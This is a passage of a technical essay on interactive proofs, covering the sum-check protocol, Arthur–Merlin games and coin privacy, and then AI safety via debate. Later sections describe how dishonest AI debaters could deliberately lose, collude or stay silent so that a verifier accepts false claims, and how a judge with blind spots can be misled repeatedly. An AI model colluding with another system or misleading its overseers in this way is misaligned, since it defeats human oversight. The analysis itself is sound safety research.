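The verifier can't trust the prover to do the reductions correctly, so it checks each one in a separate round. Suppose the claim is that L(p) equals v at a point r drawn earlier. The prover sends p, and the verifier checks that (1 − r) · p(0) + r · p(1) = v. It then draws a new random value for the same variable and continues with the claim about p at that value.

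In the example, the reduced polynomial 5 − 9y has the value −85, or 16 modulo 101, at y = 10. An honest prover sends the unreduced polynomial 5 − 29y + 20y². The verifier uses its values at y = 0 and y = 1 to compute (1 − 10) · 5 + 10 · (−4) = −85, which matches the claim. If the verifier then draws 3, the next claim is that P(5, 3), the value of the unreduced polynomial at y = 3, is 5 − 87 + 180 = 98. As before, a prover that starts this round with a false claim must send a wrong polynomial to pass the check, and a wrong polynomial is unlikely to have the right value at the new point.

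### Keeping the numbers small

The value of a formula can also become enormous. Mittmann's example is "for all x₁, ..., for all x_(k−1), there is x_k such that x_k OR NOT x_k", which is trivially true. The "there is" gives 1 + 1 = 2, and each of the k − 1 "for all" quantifiers squares the result, so the value is 2^(2^(k−1)). For k = 4 that is 256. For k = 101, the value has 2^100 + 1 binary digits, too many for the prover to write down.

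Remainders on division by a prime p are short, but if the number belonging to a true formula is a multiple of p, its remainder is 0 and the formula looks false. The choice of p therefore depends on the formula. Mittmann shows that the number for a formula of length n is at most 2^(2^n), and that there are more than 2^n primes between 2^n and 2^(3n). A positive number divisible by all these primes would be at least as large as their product, which is far greater than 2^(2^n). So at least one of the primes does not divide the number, and an honest prover can find it.

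The untrusted prover can be allowed to choose the prime p because the choice doesn't help it when the formula is false. The number is then 0, which leaves remainder 0 when divided by any prime. The verifier only has to check that p is in the required range and is prime. In Babai's account, the prover supplies a short certificate that p is prime. The verifier could also test this itself, using the polynomial-time method that Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published in 2004.

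Katz avoids the problem by translating "there is x" in the same way as OR, as 1 − (1 − p(0))(1 − p(1)). Every formula then has the value 1 or 0, so any prime works. "There is" now doubles the degree as well, but this makes little difference with a reduction after every quantifier.

### Rounds, field size and error

Katz's version starts from the condition, reduces the degree of all n variables, and removes the last quantifier. It then reduces the degree of the remaining n − 1 variables and removes the next quantifier, and so on. The verifier and prover go through these steps in reverse order, one round per step, so the protocol takes n(n + 3)/2 rounds. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) likewise gives a number of rounds proportional to n² for Shamir's protocol, with a prover that needs only polynomial memory.

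The chance that a random draw lets a cheating prover escape detection is at most 1/p for each of the n quantifiers. For each reduction, it is at most 2/p, except in the n reductions closest to the condition, where the polynomials still have their original degree and the bound is 3m/p. Katz adds these bounds to get a total error of at most (3mn + n²)/p.

For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, this means 5,150 rounds and a total error of at most 130,000/p. With the 19-digit prime 2^61 − 1, the verifier accepts a false formula less than once in ten trillion attempts. The prover sends two or three numbers in most rounds and up to 1,201 in the hundred longest. Its messages total about a megabyte.

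A larger field reduces the error further, by half for each additional binary digit of p. In the version with simple formulas, the prime is already at least 2^n because of the argument about divisors, so the error shrinks exponentially as formulas get longer. Minea uses a field of about n⁴ elements for a formula of size n, which reduces the error to about 1/n.

Researchers still use Shen's reduction. *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems* (2026), for example, first adds variables to a quantified formula so that every polynomial has degree at most two in each variable. The reduction then needs T operations, where T grows with the square of the formula's length, and a field of only 8(T + 1) elements. Each operation has at most two unlucky draws, so the total error is below 2T/(8(T + 1)), which is less than a quarter. Requiring the prover to pass ten independent runs would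 bring the error below one in a million.

These pieces complete the proof that PSPACE lies in IP. After translating its question into a formula, the verifier only has to draw random numbers, check small equations and evaluate the condition's polynomial once.

### What the polynomials are for

Polynomials appear in the proof but not in the theorem, so the proof may not need them. They are usually explained as an *error-correcting code*, a way of writing messages with so much redundancy that the encodings of any two different messages differ in most places. Engineers use such codes to recover data from scratched discs and noisy radio links.

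Meir, in *IP = PSPACE using Error-Correcting Codes*, gives the example of a verifier that must distinguish a condition that no setting of n true/false variables satisfies from one that exactly one setting satisfies. Listing each condition's truth value for every setting produces two lists of 2^n entries that differ in only one entry, so random spot checks would almost never find the difference. If the verifier could read the lists encoded with an error-correcting code, it would only need to compare them at one random position, because the encodings differ at nearly every position.

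Straight lines give a small example of such a code. Over the field of 101 elements, the line that equals a at 0 and b at 1 encodes the pair (a, b) as its 101 values. Two different lines agree on at most one point, so the encodings of two different pairs differ in at least 100 of the 101 places. For a condition with two variables, the truth values form a two-by-two square. Extending each row to a full line, and then each column, gives a grid of 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. If two squares differ in just one corner, their grids differ in at least 10,000 entries. Coding theorists call the resulting code the *tensor product* of the line code with itself.

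Meir points out that the standard proof does not quite follow this picture. The condition "x AND NOT x" is always false, so its list of truth values contains only zeros, and the proper encoding would be zero everywhere. Arithmetization instead gives x(1 − x), or x − x², which was the true first message in the example with 101 elements. This polynomial is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Because of this mismatch, it was unclear whether the proof works because polynomials are a good code or because of another of their properties.

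Meir showed that the proof of IP = PSPACE doesn't need polynomials. The sum-check protocol works for any tensor product of codes. Leaving one variable open and summing over the others always gives a codeword of the basic code, and two different codewords differ in most places, just as two different low-degree polynomials do in the usual proof. To handle AND, he constructed codes in which multiplying two codewords entry by entry gives a codeword of a related code. The algebraic trick x² = x makes no sense for general codes, so he replaced degree reduction with another use of sum-check, adapting an idea of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

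His proof is somewhat more complicated than the usual one, and it works only with error-correcting codes that have the structure needed to make sums and products manageable. Polynomials are convenient because they already have this structure. But other codes can also let the verifier catch a lie, because they too can spread a single wrong truth value over almost all the places where the verifier might look.

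## What randomness does in each model

If the verifier cannot toss coins, a single prover can convince it only of statements in NP, however many messages they exchange. The prover knows the verifier's program and has unlimited computing power, so it can work out every question in advance and send the whole conversation, questions included, as one message. The verifier then only has to check that it would have asked those questions and accepted those answers. The message is therefore a written proof of polynomial length, as NP requires. As Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson point out in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, interactive proofs go beyond written ones only because the verifier can toss coins.

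Debate reaches PSPACE without coins because Bob asks the questions. Alice may be able to predict Bob's moves too, but the verifier can't check her predictions, since it can rerun its own program but not Bob's. She could write down moves for Bob that let her win.

Babai and Moran (1988) also stress that the verifier must toss the coins itself, which makes it hard to convince anyone else afterwards. Someone who reads the transcript later can't tell whether the questions were random or chosen to suit the answers. If the verifier asks only one random question, at the start, people could agree on a certified random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter, and keep the prover's reply for later generations. This doesn't work if the verifier has to toss more coins after a reply, because the prover would know those coins before replying.

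### Maximum, minimum and average

The possible conversations form a tree in both models, with the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0, at the end of every branch. To find out how a debate ends under best play, one works back from the verdicts, taking the maximum at Alice's turns and the minimum at Bob's. In an interactive proof the prover's turns also take the maximum, but the verifier's turns take the average over its coin tosses. The number that reaches the root is the probability that the verifier accepts when the prover plays as well as possible. Laud and Kuzovkin (2011), in *Complexity Theory*, write it as

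avg over x₁, max over y₁, ..., avg over xₙ, max over yₙ of A(w, x₁, y₁, ..., xₙ, yₙ),

where w is the question, the x's are the verifier's coin tosses, the y's are the prover's replies, and A is 1 if the verifier accepts.

A machine can compute this with polynomial memory, which proves that IP lies in PSPACE. It goes through the conversations one at a time, as it would for a debate, except that it must store fractions. In a conversation of 300 one-bit moves, half of them coin tosses, each average is a whole number divided by at most 2^150, so it takes about 150 bits to write down. Storing one such number for each of the 300 turns takes about 45,000 bits.

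The formula applies when the prover sees the coins. If the verifier keeps them secret, then at the end of each conversation the machine counts the strings of coin tosses that would have made the verifier ask exactly those questions and then accept. On the way back to the root, it adds up the counts at the verifier's turns and takes the largest at the prover's. Dividing the final count by the number of possible strings gives the probability of acceptance.

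The next table shows Alice's best chance of winning with three formulas. In the first two columns of numbers, she plays the ordinary game on bits. Bob chooses the "for all" bits in one of these columns, and a fair coin chooses them in the other. The last column gives the best chance any prover has in Shamir's protocol.

| Formula | Against Bob | Against a coin | Shamir's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
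| ∀x ∃y (y ≠ x), true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ∃x ∀y (y ≠ x), false | 0 | 1/2 | at most 4/101 (p = 101) |
| for all x₁, ..., x₁₀₀, (x₁ OR ... OR x₁₀₀), false | 0 | 1 − 2^−100 | below 10^−14 (p = 2^61 − 1) |

Random moves are nearly as good as the best ones in Shamir's protocol, but they are a poor substitute for Bob's moves in the ordinary game.

### Games against nature

*Games against nature* (Papadimitriou, 1985) studies games in which one player tries to win and the other only tosses coins. According to *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998), the claim being decided is true if the first player can win with probability at least 1/2, and false otherwise. Papadimitriou proved that these games also decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

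Games against random coin tosses can reach PSPACE, as a formula with 100 "for all" bits shows. Suppose a coin chooses those bits. If the formula is true, Alice can win every time, because she has a strategy that works against any opponent. If it is false, every strategy loses to at least one of the 2^100 possible sequences of tosses, so she wins with probability at most 1 − 2^−100. An extra opening toss that makes Alice lose on tails moves the threshold from 1 to 1/2. She then wins with probability exactly 1/2 if the formula is true, and very slightly less if it is false.

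A verifier with limited time can't make use of such a small difference. Even without the extra toss, it might need about 2^100 plays of a false formula to see Alice lose once. The Arthur–Merlin games of Babai and Moran are games against nature with a gap, meaning that Merlin's best chance of winning must be above 2/3 if the claim is true and below 1/3 if it is false. A few dozen plays are then enough to tell the two cases apart with good confidence. These games still cover all of PSPACE, because Shamir's protocol creates a gap where the game on bits has almost none.

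The gap also has consequences for games of chance. One example is solitaire Mah-Jongg, in which the player removes matching pairs of tiles without knowing what lies underneath. In *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues show that if the set of tiles can be arbitrarily large, even roughly estimating the player's best chance of winning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

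### A fixed number of rounds

Coin flips can replace Bob when the number of rounds may grow with the question, but probably not when the number is fixed. Babai and Moran proved that any Arthur–Merlin game with a fixed number of messages greater than two can be shortened to two messages. In the shortened game, Arthur sends a random string, Merlin replies, and Arthur decides. The problems that such games can settle form the class *AM*.

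The proof changes the order of the moves. Suppose Merlin sends a message x of 100 bits, Arthur answers with a random string y, and Merlin finishes with a message z. If the claim is false, Merlin can win on at most a third of Arthur's strings, whatever x he sends. In the new game, Arthur first sends 2,000 random strings. Merlin must choose a single x for all of them but may choose a different z for each, and he has to win on more than half of the strings.

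Merlin now sees the coins before he chooses x, which reduces the game from three messages to two. The test still works. If the claim is false, the chance that any given x wins on more than half the boards is below 2^−169. There are only 2^100 possible messages x, so the chance that any of them does so is below 2^−69. If the claim is true, the x that Merlin would have sent in the old game almost certainly still wins on most boards.

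Each such change multiplies the number of boards, so it can be repeated only a fixed number of times before the game becomes too long. For longer games, Babai and Moran have Arthur pick one board at random and continue only on that one. This halves the number of messages and can be repeated any fixed number of times, but if the number of messages grows with the size of the question, it will still do so after the halvings.

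Arthur can move early because most of his strings are good replies to any given message, but Bob may have only one good reply and has to hear Alice before he knows which it is. Suppose Alice chooses a 100-bit string and Bob wins if he copies it. He always wins if he moves second, but if he has to write down 2,000 guesses beforehand, Alice can pick a string that isn't on his list.

Most complexity theorists believe that each level of the polynomial hierarchy is larger than the one below, which would mean that every extra turn makes debates more powerful. A debate needs only one message to settle the claim that no 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another, because Bob can name such a group if there is one. If AM contained all claims of this kind, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, and debates with any larger fixed number of turns would be no more powerful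 than debates with two. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos proved this, and Babai and Moran derive it from their own theorem in a few lines. This is strong evidence that coins and opponents differ in short conversations, but it is not a proof, because it relies on the belief that the levels of the hierarchy all differ, and proving that would also prove P ≠ NP.

### Private and public coins

Arthur shows Merlin his coin flips, while the verifier of Goldwasser and colleagues may hide them. Hiding them seems essential in the best-known example of an interactive proof, which Goldreich and colleagues devised for *graph non-isomorphism*. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. For example, a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point, but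 no relabelling turns one into the other.

To show that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover can simply state the relabelling. To show that they are not, it would seem to have to rule out every relabelling, and a graph with 100 points has about 10^158 of them. The interactive proof avoids this:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It relabels the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
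3. The prover has to say which graph the verifier chose.

If the two graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell which one the verifier relabelled. If they are isomorphic, the relabelled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. If the prover could see the coin flip that chose the graph, it would always answer correctly and the test would be worthless.

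Goldwasser and Sipser nevertheless proved that every problem that has a proof with private coins also has one with public coins, which needs at most two extra messages. In their method, the prover shows that a certain set is large. For two graphs with six points, the set can consist of every relabelled copy of either graph, each paired with every symmetry of that copy. The hexagon has 60 different copies with 12 symmetries each, and the pair of triangles has 10 copies with 72 symmetries each, so each graph contributes 720 pairs. The set has 1,440 pairs if the two graphs are not isomorphic, but only 720 if they are, because isomorphic graphs have the same copies.

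To tell 720 pairs from 1,440 without counting them, the verifier chooses a random rule that assigns each possible pair to one of 4,096 boxes, picks a box at random, and asks the prover for a pair in that box. The prover also states the relabelling, so the verifier can check each pair. The prover can find a pair at most 18 percent of the time if there are 720, and at least 28 percent of the time if there are 1,440, so enough repetitions tell the two cases apart. The verifier doesn't need to hide the rule or the box, because the prover can use them only to look for a pair.

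The honest prover may need more than polynomial time to carry out the conversion, even if the original prover runs in polynomial time. *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (Arnon and Rothblum, 2021) shows that no general method can avoid this if it uses the original prover and verifier only as black boxes. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. So although public and private coins settle the same problems, a prover with limited time may need the verifier to keep its coins secret.

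### Whether coins help a debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that letting the verifier in a debate toss coins only slightly reduces the number of bits it must read, if one counts bits of both the question and the debate. For a yes-or-no question about n bits whose answer can depend on each of them, such as whether the number of ones is even, a verifier that may toss coins and err a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. When n is a million, that is 17 bits, compared with a minimum of 20 for a verifier without coins.

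For each position i, the proof finds two inputs that differ only in bit i but have opposite answers. Alice follows her honest strategy for the input on which she is right, and Bob follows his for the other. The resulting transcript is a proper debate about either input, because one debater is following an honest strategy in each case. The verifier can therefore tell the two cases apart only by reading bit i.

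If the verifier reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits, there are fewer than n/8 positions it could ever read, even if it chooses each one based on the bits it has already read. For at least seven eighths of the positions, it never reads the bit that matters, so it gives the same verdict on both inputs and is wrong on one of them. It therefore errs on at least 7/16 of the inputs, which is more than a third. Tossing coins doesn't help, because a randomized verifier chooses at random among deterministic ones, each of which errs on at least 7/16 of the inputs.

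Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show how to replace a verifier that flips coins with one that doesn't. If the original verifier reads q bits, and the question and the debate together have N bits, the new one reads fewer than q + log₂ N + 10 bits. Its decision is the majority vote among 12N fixed ways of reading the transcript, chosen so that the vote is always right. The verifier would have to read far too much to count the votes itself, so the debaters argue about the vote and the verifier checks the one step they dispute. With q = 17 and N = 4 million, it reads fewer than 49 bits.

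Coins help much more if the limit on how much the verifier can read applies only to the debate and not to the question. Condon and colleagues showed in the 1990s that, for a question of length n, such a verifier can judge any PSPACE debate with about log n coin tosses by reading a constant number of the debate's bits. The debaters write their moves in a redundant code, so a few random checks are likely to expose a false move. This works even if one of the debaters only tosses coins. A verifier without coins of its own that always read the same ten bits could try all 1,024 ways of filling them in and work out the best play itself, so it would not need the debaters.

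### Questions about random processes

Debate needs randomness when the question is about chance. Neither debater can be trusted to choose the random events, because Alice could make a false claim look true and Bob could make a true one look false. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* solves this with a protocol in which neither debater controls the random outcomes.

The debaters go through the process one bit at a time. The claim in dispute is that the process ends in "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and if it is false, the probability is below 1/3. In each round:

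1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given what has happened so far.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. To ensure this, the protocol puts the requests to separate copies of the debaters that cannot communicate.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. The next bit is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise.
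4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that Alice's probability is wrong.

If Alice says 0.75 and the two debaters' numbers are 0.83 and 0.46, the sum is 1.29. Dropping the whole part leaves 0.29, which is below 0.75, so the next bit is 1. This is fair as long as one debater is honest. If Bob's number is uniformly random, adding any number Alice chooses only shifts it, wrapping around at 1, and the result is still uniform.

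If Bob never stops the debate, the verifier accepts the last bit as the answer. If Bob stops it, the verifier repeats the disputed step many times and compares the result with Alice's probability. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because of a flaw in its methods. She has to give the probability that a human rater would agree that the study is flawed. If she says 3/4 and Bob objects, the verifier asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

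Small errors can escape this check and add up. Suppose a process takes a majority vote among 10,000 raters, each of whom says "yes" with probability 50 percent. The majority says "yes" about half the time, but if Alice overstates each rater's probability by one percentage point, that rises to about 98 percent. The theorem therefore limits how sensitive the process may be, using a *Lipschitz condition*. A process is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every random answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final "yes" by less than Kδ.

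Under this condition, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when the claim is true, and a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 when it is false. These figures are the original 2/3 and 1/3, adjusted to allow for error. In the false case, Alice's undetected misstatements can add 1/150 to the 1/3, mistakes in Bob's sampling can add 1/25, and mistakes in the verifier's sampling can add 1/50, for a total of 2/5. Repeating the debate widens the gap, and with 1,000 debates the majority verdict is wrong less than once in a hundred million times.

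The number of judgements the verifier samples grows with the square of K. With the constants in the published proof, the verifier needs about 20 million judgements to settle one objection even when K is 1, though nobody has tried to make those constants small. The protocol reduces the verifier's work on long processes only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. A majority vote among evenly divided raters narrowly fails this condition, because its K is about 0.8 times the square root of the number of raters.

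## Completeness and soundness: what is guaranteed, and against whom

Every debate and every interactive proof has two probability bounds, c and s, like the 3/5 and 2/5 in the debate about a random process. *Completeness* guarantees that an honest prover gets a true claim accepted with probability at least c. *Soundness* guarantees that the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most s. Soundness holds against any prover in an interactive proof, but in a debate it requires an honest debater on the other side.

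### The two pairs of definitions

An interactive proof has a verifier V and an honest prover P, which must meet two conditions:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, V accepts with probability at least c after talking to P.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, V accepts with probability at most s after talking to any prover P* whatever.

"Any prover" includes one that has unlimited computing power, one that has access to the verifier's program, and one that sends nonsense. Some practical protocols are sound only against provers with limited computing time. In Shamir's protocol, the completeness probability c is 1, and the soundness error s can be made arbitrarily small.

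*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* defines a debate by a verifier V and two prescribed strategies, A for Alice and B for Bob. Here c must be above 1/2 and s below it:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true and Alice follows A, V picks Alice with probability at least c, whatever strategy B′ Bob uses.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false and Bob follows B, V picks Alice with probability at most s, whatever strategy A′ Alice uses.

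Soundness in an interactive proof must hold against every prover (∀P*), while soundness in a debate requires a strategy for Bob that works against every opponent (∃B ∀A′). The verifier in a debate therefore needs Bob's help to reject a false claim.

Completeness and soundness are symmetric in a debate. If the claim is false, an honest Bob wins with probability at least 1 − s, so the debate's soundness is Bob's completeness. If Alice and Bob swap roles and the claim is negated, the same protocol decides the negated claim. An interactive proof lacks this symmetry because no one argues against the prover.

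Shamir's protocol becomes a debate if Bob draws the random numbers instead of the verifier. An honest Alice with a true claim passes every check whatever numbers Bob sends, so completeness holds against any Bob. If the claim is false, an honest Bob only has to draw at random after each of Alice's messages, and her chance of passing is as small as in the original protocol. But a Bob who wants Alice to win can choose numbers that help her. In the example over the field of 101 elements, the cheating prover sent x in place of x − x². These polynomials agree at 0, so if Bob chooses 0, the verifier accepts a false formula. In the original protocol, the verifier draws the numbers itself, so it doesn't have to trust anyone else to draw them at random.

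### When provers lie or blunder

The guarantees differ most when provers are dishonest. An interactive proof has only one prover, so in that setting "two dishonest provers" means two AI systems that work out the prover's answers together.

| Provers | Interactive proof | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| All honest and capable | V accepts true claims and rejects false ones | V gives the right verdict |
| One dishonest | V rejects false claims but may also reject true ones | V gives the right verdict if the honest debater argues for the true answer |
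| Two dishonest | V rejects false claims but may also reject true ones | No guarantee |
| One or more incompetent | V rejects false claims but may also reject true ones | V gives the right verdict only if the debater on the true side plays well enough |

All entries hold up to the error probabilities c and s allow.

Even when both debaters are honest, one of them may have to defend a falsehood. If the rules assign Alice the "yes" side, being honest means only that she follows her prescribed strategy, and she should lose when the answer is "no". If each debater instead announces its own answer before the debate, two honest debaters give the same answer and the verifier has nothing to judge.

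The choice between these rules also matters when one debater is dishonest. Debate is often summarised as guaranteeing that the verifier reaches the right conclusion if at least one debater is honest. This holds when the debaters choose their own answers, but not always when their sides are assigned. With chosen answers, if the other debater agrees with the honest one, their shared answer is right. If they disagree, the honest debater defends the true answer and has a forced win. With assigned sides, a dishonest debater can lose on purpose. For example, suppose the formula is ∀x ∃y (y ≠ x), which is true. Bob follows his strategy and picks x = 0, Alice deliberately answers y = 0, and the verifier declares the formula false.

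Two dishonest debaters can get any false claim accepted if they cooperate. In the debate about primes, Alice falsely claimed that there are 19 primes below 64 and split them into 11 in the lower half and 8 in the upper half. The count of 11 is correct, so if Bob challenges the lower half, Alice can tell the truth from then on and the verifier accepts the wrong total. Bob gives up a certain win by doing this, so the rules discourage it, but training may not produce debaters that take every win.

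This matters after training too. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes a setup in which human raters act as the verifier only during training. When people later use the system, Alice and Bob still debate, but the users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. Bob's silence may mean that Alice is right, that he has missed a flaw, or that he is helping her.

Dishonest provers gain nothing by cooperating in an interactive proof, because a single prover with unlimited computing power could do anything two could do together, and soundness already holds against that prover.

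Mistakes have different effects in the two models. Suppose a prover defending the true formula ∀x ∃y (y ≠ x) in Shamir's protocol should send 5 − 29y + 20y² but mistakenly sends 5 − 29y + 21y². The values at 0 and 1 now add up to 2 instead of 1, so the verifier rejects the formula. However, no mistake by the prover is likely to make the verifier accept a false formula.

In a debate, a blunder can produce a wrong answer, as Alice's bad first move in Bun's formula did. A later blunder can do the same. Suppose Alice correctly says that there are 18 primes below 64 but splits them into 10 and 8, when the correct split is 11 and 7. Bob challenges the upper half and follows the error down to a single number that Alice counted as prime but isn't. The verifier then rejects the correct total. It checked each step correctly, but Alice's false statement was about the split, and the debate was supposed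 to settle the total.

Some incompetence is hard to avoid. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* classifies ways of training AI by the problems they would solve if the resulting models were optimal. In the comments on the post, one reader argued that if P and PSPACE differ, no machine we can build will play optimally on every PSPACE question. Guarantees about optimal play would then not establish that real systems trained by debate are safe. Another reader replied that such results are still useful, just as people trust a learning algorithm more if they can prove that it would find the best policy with unlimited data and computing power. The objection is strongest for large questions, since debaters can count the primes below 64 correctly without being optimal on all of PSPACE.

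### What a rejection means

A prover's failure to convince the verifier in an interactive proof does not show that the claim is false. The prover may be too weak to prove a true claim, or may choose not to.

How much the verifier should learn from a rejection therefore depends on what it knows about the prover. Suppose the verifier initially gives the claim a 50 percent chance of being true, and s is close to zero. If it knows that this prover can convince it of 90 percent of true claims, a rejection lowers the chance to about 9 percent. If the prover can convince it of only 10 percent of true claims, the chance is still about 47 percent. Completeness does not help, because it applies only to an honest prover.

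A debate always has a winner. The verifier concludes that the claim is true if Alice wins and false if Bob wins, with the same confidence either way. This is convenient if the debaters are good, but the verifier cannot report that neither of them understood the question.

For every problem in PSPACE, a single prover can also establish that the answer is "no", but it has to prove this as a separate claim. A machine that decides the problem with polynomial memory can reverse its final answer without using more memory, so the opposite problem is also in PSPACE and has its own interactive proof.

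To show that a quantified formula is false, the prover proves its negation, which is formed by swapping "there is" and "for all" and negating the condition at the end. For example, the false formula ∃x ∀y (y ≠ x) becomes ∀x ∃y (y = x), which is true because y can take the same value as x. The condition y = x translates into xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). For either value of x, the sum over y is 1, so the formula's number is the product over x, 1 · 1 = 1, and the prover can defend it in the usual way.

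Counting is sometimes a more direct way to prove a claim. In *PHYS771 Lecture 16*, from a course on quantum computing, Aaronson imagines an alien that wants to convince us that no setting of the variables satisfies a given formula. The alien claims that the number of satisfying settings is 0, and we check this with the sum-check protocol. The same method can show that no 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another, a claim for which nobody knows a short written proof.

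The verifier can therefore ask the prover to answer "yes" or "no" and then to prove that answer. The result is a proven "yes", a proven "no" or a failed proof, from which the verifier learns only about the prover. Whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

### Repetition and systematic mistakes

Both models allow some error, and repetition can make it very small. If c is 1, the verifier can run an interactive proof k times with new coin tosses and accept only if the prover passes every time. An honest prover with a true claim always passes. A dishonest prover with a false claim passes each run with probability at most s, even if it adapts to earlier runs, so it passes all k runs with probability at most s^k. With s = 1/3, thirteen runs bring this below one in a million.

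If an honest prover sometimes fails, the verifier can't require success in every run, so it takes the majority verdict. Majority voting also works for debates, which is why c and s have to be on opposite sides of 1/2. With c = 2/3 and s = 1/3, about 250 runs make the chance of a wrong majority less than one in a million. Debates without randomness have c = 1 and s = 0, so they don't need repetition.

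These calculations assume that each run gives the right verdict with probability above 1/2, whatever happened in the other runs. A human judge may not meet this condition. Suppose that on a certain question a misleading argument persuades the judge 60 percent of the time. After 250 debates, the majority verdict is wrong with probability above 99 percent. This does not contradict the theorem, because a debate with such a judge doesn't satisfy the definition. But the judge can't detect the error from the verdicts, because a reliably correct judge would also produce a large and consistent majority.

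Adding more judges helps only if they don't share the same mistake, and better judges help more. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer. Debate did better only when the judge, a weaker AI model, was above a certain level of ability. This threshold fits the theory, in which the verifier may be much weaker than the debaters but must be able to judge the final step correctly.

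A verifier in an interactive proof can also make systematic mistakes. If its program has a bug, or if it translates the question into the wrong formula, repeating the protocol will only confirm the wrong answer. People can check the program and the formula before the prover says anything, since both are written down, but a judge's blind spots are harder to inspect in advance.

### Proving who wins at chess

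Aaronson uses chess to explain how strong the guarantee of an interactive proof is. A superintelligent alien could prove to us whether White can force a win, Black can, or the game is a draw. If it just played against us and won, "then all we'd know is that it's a better chess player".

For this to work, the length of the game must be limited. Under the fifty-move rule, a game is drawn once each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Captured pieces don't return and pawns never move backwards, so the number of captures and pawn moves on an n-by-n board is at most polynomial in n. The length of the game is therefore at most polynomial too. Without such a limit, Aaronson notes, convincing us would require two provers.

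To prove that chess is a draw, the alien would need two "no" answers, one to whether White can force a win and one to whether Black can. It would prove each with Shamir's protocol, without having to show us a single good move.

*The Fable of the Chessmaster* retells a story Aaronson heard from Steven Rudich. A bearded man on a street corner says he is God and offers to prove it at chess. After beating Kasparov, he adds that it is mathematically impossible to beat him when he plays White. A member of the crowd points out that no number of wins could show this in a human lifetime, because there are more sequences of moves than atoms in the universe. But the crowd can become as confident of the claim as it likes by asking the man a short series of random questions, each following up on his last answer.

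However, the proof is about chess, not the man's general ability. In a comment on the story, a reader, Andy D, pointed out that a clever trick might win from the opening position and take no superhuman calculation once someone has found it. Andy D suggested that the crowd test whether the man has mastered the game by choosing random positions on larger boards and asking for a proof of who wins from each one.

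A chess game against Kasparov resembles a debate in which Kasparov plays Bob. If his opponent wins as White, this shows that White can force a win only if Kasparov would have won or drawn from any position where that was possible, which no human can guarantee. A game between two aliens far better at chess than any human would be much better evidence. If both played perfectly, one game would be enough to find out whether White can force a win, and the judge would only have to know the rules.

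### What a bystander can conclude

If White wins against a Black player who always avoids defeat when possible, then White had a forced win. White's victory is therefore as good as a proof of the forced win to anyone who knows that Black plays this well. But the record of the game contains only the result, not Black's ability, so a bystander has to learn about that ability in some other way.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* draws the same distinction for training. A human may have good reason to trust an optimal model's answer to any PSPACE question without being able to verify it. According to the post, debate reaches only NP if the answers must be ones a human can verify in polynomial time. This is because a debate transcript that convinces a reader who trusts neither debater is a proof of polynomial length. For example, a list of 300 mutual friends is such a transcript, but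 the record of a chess game usually isn't.

The transcript of an interactive proof isn't enough to convince a bystander either, as Babai and Moran pointed out. The bystander has to believe that the verifier drew each number at random after receiving the prover's message. They don't need to know anything about the prover, not even whether it was trying to deceive the verifier.

Bystanders who are present at an interactive proof can check it for themselves by rolling dice in public after each of the prover's answers. Everyone who trusts the dice can then trust the result. Public dice don't help people watching a debate, because they doubt whether the loser could have done better. If the debate were a chess game that White won, they could ask other strong players to take Black's side. Each further defeat would make it more plausible that White has a forced win, but there would always be far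 more games left than anyone could play.

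## Questions that depend on human judgment

Suppose a company has an AI system draft a long contract and wants to know whether every clause is acceptable. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses contracts and laws as its main example because misplaced commas in them have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A lawyer can judge whether a given clause is acceptable, but nobody can write that judgment down as a formula. Debate can handle questions like this, but Shamir's protocol in its original form cannot.

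### Oracles

Complexity theorists model such a source of answers as an *oracle*, which answers queries but whose workings no party can inspect. An oracle A is a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. A machine writes down a string z and receives A(z) in a single step. In doubly-efficient debate, the oracle stands for human judgement and other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. A human rater answers the verifier's queries, while debaters predict what the rater would say to theirs, so only the verifier's queries take up people's time.

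PSPACE^A is the class of problems that a machine can solve with polynomial memory if it can query an oracle A. IP^A is the class of problems that have an interactive proof when the prover and the verifier can both query A. A theorem *relativizes* if it remains true when every party can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Most theorems about complexity classes do. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow counted hundreds of results from the two decades before 1994 and found that the only ones that failed to relativize were some of those on interactive proofs.

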